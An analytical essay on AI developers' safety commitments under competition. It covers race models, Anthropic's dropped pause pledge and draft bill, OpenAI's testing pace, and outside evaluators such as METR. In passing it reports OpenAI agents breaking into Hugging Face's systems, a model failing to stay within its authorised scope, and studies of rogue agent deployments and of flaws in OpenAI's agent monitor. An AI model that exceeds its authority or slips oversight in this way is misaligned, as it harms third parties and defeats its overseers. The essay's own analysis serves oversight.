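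## Safety promises under competition: Anthropic's pledge to pause and OpenAI's pace of release

Inside OpenAI, safety researchers had to compete with product teams for chips. Developers also compete with each other, and one that spends three extra months testing a model gives its rivals that time to catch up or pull ahead. This makes safety promises harder to keep, even when managers and staff want to keep them.

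### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models this pressure as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so more safety makes a team slower. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

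A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon) raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, and this costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

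s = μ/(e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise, safety falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile. Safety rises with μ, because when μ is high, ability matters more to winning than risk-taking does.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. When it leads the runner-up by Δ, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (e = 1) therefore accepts an 80% chance of disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to the case μ = 2.

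| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is higher when teams know where they stand. Without this information, a team has to choose one level of safety for all situations. Knowing that it is weak gives a team a reason to take more risks, and so does knowing that it leads with a rival close behind.

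The other patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. The race has one finish line, and each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can earn a reputation for care. Taken literally, the result about information is also a reason not to publish what AI models can do, although many safety frameworks require it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

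### When trust makes restraint possible

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, examines how AI developers might cooperate on safety. It treats safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them were careful but each expects to do better by racing. Whether a company should hold back depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same, and on how it would fare in either case.

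| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 8 | 0 |
| Developer races | 6 | 3 |

If p is the probability that the rival is careful, the developer should be careful when

8p > 6p + 3(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 60%. Trust, in the sense of a high p, makes restraint rational here. But if the prize for racing against a careful rival rises from 6 to 9, racing is better whatever the rival does and no amount of trust is enough. Reducing what a careful developer loses can help a great deal. If it gets 2 instead of 0 when its rival races, it only needs p to be above a third.

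Laws, liability and customers can all change these payoffs. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason drug companies, which also gain from releasing products early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They also compare the self-regulation of American nuclear plants with that of the chemical industry. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

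They also see more benefit in sharing information than the race model suggests. A company that shows its rivals it is being careful gives them a reason to be careful too. The two papers are compatible because the race model deals with information about capability, while the other paper deals mainly with information about conduct. In practice, the two kinds are hard to separate because the same document, such as a report on a new model's dangerous abilities, often reveals both.

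### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each with protections the company had to put in place before moving on to more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, delay their release, or both, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. GovAI counts 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks.

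The May 2025 version still contained Anthropic's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But it had already relaxed one detail by no longer requiring security at the level then in question to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees who could steal a model made little difference to the risk.

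### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that, on its own, it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations. An appendix on when Anthropic will still delay mostly concerns "highly capable" models, defined for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

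| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it can |
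| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in the appendix but follows from it. This situation is also the most dangerous one in the race model, since a leader's safety falls towards zero as its lead shrinks.

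PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that the company had dropped explicit references to pausing. This slightly overstates the change, since the first two rows include promises to delay. In April Anthropic clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, though it would have that freedom without a policy.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a roadmap of safety goals, on which it promised to grade itself publicly, and a commitment to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. By April it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal review of its data retention. Goals like these are easier to fulfill than a promise to pause, because they don't require the company to give up a launch.

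### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic's main reason for revising its pledge to pause was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise*, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

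Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now considered any AI developer's safety promises worthless. They asked why anyone else should make a commitment that the company couldn't keep.

Karnofsky is right about the text, but the critics have a good case about what Anthropic led people to expect. A company that advertises its promise to pause as the most notable part of its policy can't expect the public to give equal weight to an escape clause. The two sides read the same policy differently, as happened with the bonuses at First Boston.

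Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up. That choice may have been getting closer, however. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research that would have triggered further requirements, but it said this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. The timing fits the economists' prediction that a promise fails when it becomes too burdensome to keep, though it can't show what Anthropic's leaders were thinking. OpenAI had similarly said in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

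The race model gives Anthropic's argument only partial support. If one of five equally hostile teams dropped out, the risk in the no-information case with μ = 2 would fall from 60% to 50%, because the remaining four would have less reason to rush. But the model treats all teams as equally careful, while Anthropic argues that it is more careful than the companies that would be left. To accept this argument, an outsider has to trust Anthropic's account of itself.

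### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the reporting channel

One of two internal safeguards that might justify such trust in Anthropic is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was meant eventually to choose a majority of the company's directors. But Anthropic said in its 2023 description of the trust that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. A reviewer of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post from the same year, doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

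The trust had no veto over the removal of the pledge. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trust's newer powers over outside reviews give it more information but don't let it stop a launch.

The other safeguard is a channel through which staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy. They can choose between at least two recipients, one of whom is an executive outside the responsible officer's chain of command. If the report is about that officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. The board gets a quarterly update on reports, including unfounded ones. Anthropic also promises that no non-disparagement agreement will stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the agreement exists, which rules out the kind of exit terms OpenAI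 used.

These rules are strong on paper, but the channel is for breaches of the policy, and the policy now forbids less. An employee who thought in 2025 that Anthropic was training a dangerous model without adequate protections could have reported a breach. Now, if Anthropic were in a close race with a careless competitor, the same employee might disagree with the decision but have no breach to report. The yearly outside review of compliance has the same limit, since it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

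Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect. In a public letter he wrote that the world was in peril, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. The letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt pressure at Anthropic, but it gave no example of a decision he opposed, so it is not evidence that he left over the pledge.

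### The draft federal bill

In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the best solution was probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers. A law could require this, and in October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had privately given a draft of one to some members of Congress.

Anthropic's draft bill would make large developers test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and admit independent evaluators. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The law would also override state rules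 on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* notes that in June Anthropic had said states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global risks, objected most to how hard Anthropic's draft bill would make it to stop a developer. A stop order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. He thought it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction the following year would count as imminent. The draft listed the power to halt dangerous models among the powers states would lose, although a drafting gap left that clause without effect. Wiblin added that Anthropic's decision to work privately had made it hard for its own staff to object. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable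 and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accused the company of putting its business interests and political risks ahead of safety.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that Anthropic had publicly advocated the ideas in it for months and that lawmakers had wanted to see them written as a bill. Under the draft, states would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. A court could halt a model that a developer was using only internally, which Mowshowitz agreed was a big improvement. Cimino also promised to revise the section on state laws. According to Wiblin, chief executive Dario Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but blamed communication.

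Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, was more favourable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and saying it gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. The draft was weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write new rules, but he thought someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry about such abuse, because the Trump administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts in February, and in June export controls forced it to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks.

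That explains why Anthropic would want a judge involved, but not why states should lose powers or why only one federal department should be able to go to court. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases before the same judge, which would guard against both an abusive administration and a negligent one. The draft would still bind Anthropic's competitors to more than they have promised voluntarily. But Anthropic gave up its own promise to pause because its rivals had not made one, so it should want a law that can make everyone pause, and this draft would make such a pause difficult to impose.

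### OpenAI's pace of release

The evidence of competitive pressure at OpenAI comes from reports of shortened safety testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to examine new models, instead of the months they once had. OpenAI attributed this to more efficient methods, including automated tests. Automation can make a short test as good as a long one for known dangers, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for.

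In an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, David Robinson described a culture of extreme confidence and "perpetual sprints" at OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. OpenAI releases models and strengthens their safeguards as problems appear, which it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

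Robinson gave the example of July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. He thought people could tolerate trial and error while the errors were small, but that more capable models required "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working and did not accuse them of bad faith.

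Robinson wanted AI developers to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He also wanted them to hire people from those industries. According to People Matters, he wrote that the problem went "deeper than specific rules or new laws", though Engadget's headline, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, suggests a call for regulation.

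The comparison with nuclear power may support regulation more strongly than Robinson does. Nuclear operators answer to a regulator and gain little from running their reactors faster than other operators do. If an AI developer hired the same experts but kept its current incentives, they would know how to be careful but wouldn't have enough time.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It did pause some training for two weeks in August 2026, and in September Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI took both steps without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which the simplest version of the race model would not predict.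 The August pause followed the Hugging Face attack, so it also fits Robinson's description of a company that learns from failures, but shelving a model because of internal tests is closer to what he asked for.

### Attempts to slow down together

If competition is the problem, developers could try to slow down together, as their employees were the first to urge. More than 1,000 people backed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that circulated among AI companies' staff in July 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he publicly attacked its safety practices and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

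Leading researchers are scarce, and some have been offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so executives have to listen to them. In 2023 OpenAI's staff brought back their chief executive by threatening to quit. Curi reports that researchers have since helped move the company from resisting regulation to supporting some of it, including a California bill on independent audits. OpenAI says it bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. Staff pressure makes it riskier for a company to break a safety promise, but only while the researchers agree with each other and rivals aren't offering them a better place to work.

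In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and said OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

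A chief executive gives up very little by agreeing that everyone should slow down, so rivals should not raise their estimate of p much when they hear it. Embedded evaluators could do more, because they might be able to confirm that a company is being careful without revealing how capable its next model is. That would build trust without giving rivals the information that makes a race more dangerous.

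None of these statements obliges a developer to slow down. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary, and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in late September is voluntary too. State laws in California, Illinois and New York are binding, but they mostly require companies to disclose their plans, tests and incidents. In early November, Anthropic's bill was still an early draft and one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Cimino has said that Anthropic will also explore how the government could adjust the pace of the whole industry.

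A court could act sooner, because eight states are suing OpenAI and have asked for an order barring it from further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If the court grants the order, OpenAI would have to stop that testing whether or not its competitors did.

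## Outside evaluators inside AI companies, 2026

An embedded evaluator can credibly vouch for a developer only if the public believes the evaluator would also report bad news. The evaluator's staff work in the developer's offices on the developer's laptops, and they need the developer's goodwill to come back. Auditors of factories and banks have long worked under similar pressures, and economists have studied when such auditors tell the truth.

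### Why an auditor might hide bad news

Jean Tirole, a French economist, modelled the problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal employs an agent to do a job and a supervisor to watch him. The agent's output depends on his effort and on conditions that he knows and the principal doesn't. When conditions are good, he can do little work, produce a mediocre result and blame bad conditions. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that conditions were good. She can't forge this proof, but she can hide it by claiming to have found nothing.

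If she reports the proof, the agent loses his easy life. Call the value of what he loses L. He would pay her up to L to keep quiet, so the principal has to make honesty worth at least L to her. Secret payments are awkward, however, and Tirole's later work with Jean-Jacques Laffont allows for this by supposing that a dollar of favours is worth only k dollars to the person who receives it, with k between 0 and 1. The supervisor then reports honestly if

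reward for honesty ≥ k × L

Suppose, hypothetically, that a finding would cost a company $10 million and that k, the share of a favour's value that reaches the auditor, is 0.2. The principal then has to make honesty worth $2 million to the auditor. It can raise the reward, make favours harder to pass on, or reduce what the company would lose from a bad report.

With AI, the public is the principal, the developer is the agent and the evaluator is the supervisor. The favour can be something other than money. For an organisation that exists to study the most advanced models, the best favour is the chance to study another one, which the developer can easily grant. The public pays nothing for an honest report, so the evaluator's rewards for honesty are its reputation, its donors' approval and a clear conscience.

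No court enforces a promise to hide evidence, so a supervisor and the agent it oversees have to trust each other to hide it together, which is easier in a long relationship. Trust between an evaluator and a company can therefore harm the public by making them more willing to protect each other, although it can also help the public by giving the evaluator access to the company.

### The Gujarat experiment

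Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They left about half of 473 factories under the old system and changed several things at once for the rest.

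- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- They sent independent engineers to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The engineers' readings put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as if the auditors had chosen numbers that would pass.

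Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest people. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most likely to face action from the regulator once it had accurate readings.

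The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment could not measure how much each one contributed. But the law required audits in both groups, so the legal requirement alone had not been enough to make them honest.

### How AI evaluation compares

METR has gone further than the Gujarat reformers on funding. It relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free access to models and free tokens, which are in effect credit for running them. METR could afford to buy its own tokens, but it depends on the companies for access to unreleased models.

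Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which looks more like the old system in Gujarat. Experts have questioned evaluators' independence for that reason, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because many firms can measure chimney emissions, but few organisations can judge how a company trains its models. Each new organisation that learns the company's secrets might also leak them.

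The lack of re-checks is probably a bigger weakness. An engineer who doubted a reading in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again. A second team can check an evaluator's conclusions about a developer's internal data only if it sees the same data, and so far developers have rarely arranged this. The evaluator's task is also less clearly defined. Gujarat had a numerical limit on soot and a regulator that could act on a reading above it, whereas AI evaluators often have to judge the likelihood of something that has never happened, and most of their readers have no power to act on the answer.

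### The pilot with four companies

METR's broadest test of these arrangements ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

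Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw text those models produce while working through a problem. Each also shared non-public information about what its models could do and how it monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could use, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

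This was more independence than METR had before, when some companies could review and approve certain reports. Those terms did not always matter much. METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 covered material such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that none affected METR's conclusions.

Under the pilot's weakest term, a company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell the public. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether a fifth joined and left because it disliked what METR was finding. The term also gave METR a reason to be tactful during the private stage, when a company could still remove itself from the report.

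METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that this affected both the offer of a silent exit and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It set a "relatively high bar" for objecting. It also dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

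Any careful author drops weak claims, but it is hard to know whether METR applied the same standard to weak claims that made a company look good. The lack of comparisons is also a drawback, because a company would have a strong reason to improve if it and the public knew it was the least careful of the four.

METR remained willing to criticise Anthropic despite their good relations. While finishing the pilot, it was also reviewing Anthropic's claims about automated AI research in the company's February risk report. In May, METR (2026) argued publicly that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too poorly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. This is fairly good evidence of METR's independence, although revealing something embarrassing that nobody outside the company knew about would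 be a harder test than criticising an argument Anthropic had already published.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In August METR took on a different kind of task, investigating an accident. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems the month before, and METR examined their behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. METR's *Featured Research* page lists the investigation as a partnership with OpenAI. METR was able to assess the Chinese DeepSeek models without their developer's involvement because anyone can download them, but only OpenAI could supply the full records of what its agents had done.

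METR published its findings on 26 August. Four weeks earlier, it had set out what questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer, what access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. Readers could therefore compare the investigation with standards METR had already stated. But METR called the investigation "brief", and an investigator who relies on one company for the records has difficulty noticing what is missing.

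### The terms of October

By October, developers and evaluators were arguing openly about publication. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR responded on 14 October with its own conditions. According to CNA's summary, METR said that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators should be able to tell the public about redactions and limits on their access.

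The next day Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

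Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The METR employees could not access customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Excluding the architecture could matter because some architectural choices affect how easily people can monitor what a model does.

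Anthropic is building a system with three tiers, which CNA described.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can make redactions, which the evaluator can publicly dispute | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

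Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can redact information only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing what the company removed. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep redactions modest, since a public complaint from METR would embarrass it.

The tiers give a nonprofit that hopes for promotion a reason to avoid annoying the company that decides on it. In Tirole's model, promotion would count as a favour. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic may well base that decision on how careful and competent the review is, but SecureBio still has a reason to avoid annoying it.

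Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established practice, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with a developer's documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week. They can both be right, since six people can see far more than none. Banks also can't send their inspectors away, a difference that more staff wouldn't remove.

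METR's other October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), still followed older rules. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

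On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, disclosed an earlier pilot at OpenAI. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from each organization tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and lent them devices that never left the building.

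OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information even from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to say that it had done so. The evaluators expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. The pilot clearly helped OpenAI find weaknesses in its defences, but it did much less to help outsiders judge how good those defences were.

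### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest test of deep access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. It examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own AI development. If the effect were large, dangerous abilities could appear faster than the company or anyone else had prepared for.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the project for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

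The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than other companies do.

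METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, but stressed how uncertain this was. If that estimate is right, a company that now moves at twice its old speed would move at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that staff in informal polls estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and a faster individual doesn't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

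METR also saw no sign of a serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times as it received more detailed information.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of the project, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It told readers that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

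METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text describe every redaction that mattered to the conclusions, although METR warned that it couldn't describe some of them clearly without revealing the redacted information. Readers can therefore see roughly where information is missing, but they can't assess it themselves.

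The data METR examined included scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods, its headcount and its spending on AI agents. Anthropic removed the more detailed description of this data from what METR published. It also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This leaves METR's tentative view of the next 12 months with almost no published support. Mowshowitz suspected that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

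Without the evidence, readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on that judgment "much more than would be ideal". For example, a reader might initially think there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled. If she believes METR would report a doubling 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the report should raise her estimate to about 63%. If she thinks the false-report rate is 40%, her estimate should rise to only 46%. With the full evidence, she could have argued about the data instead of guessing how reliable METR is.

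Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

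This argument is serious because a rival that learned which parts of research benefit most from AI would know where to invest, and in the race model, information about capability usually makes everyone less careful. But McCandlish also gave a commercial reason that justifies hiding much the same facts, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic removed a particular passage to protect the public or its lead.

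It is also hard to say whether Anthropic would have preferred a higher or lower estimate from METR. In Tirole's model, everyone knows what the agent would like to hide. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. Investors might welcome news that it was improving its models twice as fast as before, while regulators might be alarmed. A reader who wanted to correct for bias would therefore not know whether to adjust METR's estimate up or down.

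### The gap between the public and private risk reports

The strongest argument for giving METR access is the difference it found between the risk report Anthropic published in August and the private version Anthropic shared with it. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

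Twofold acceleration matters because Anthropic has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. KSL reported that METR told the public the published report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

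Anthropic's public wording was technically consistent with its central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold. No outsider could have discovered this without the private version. METR reported the omission two or three weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares, when the company had a strong reason to want its published reports to look reliable. This disclosure is better evidence of METR's independence than its criticism in May, because it revealed something the public didn't know about Anthropic.

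### Whether access makes evaluators dependent

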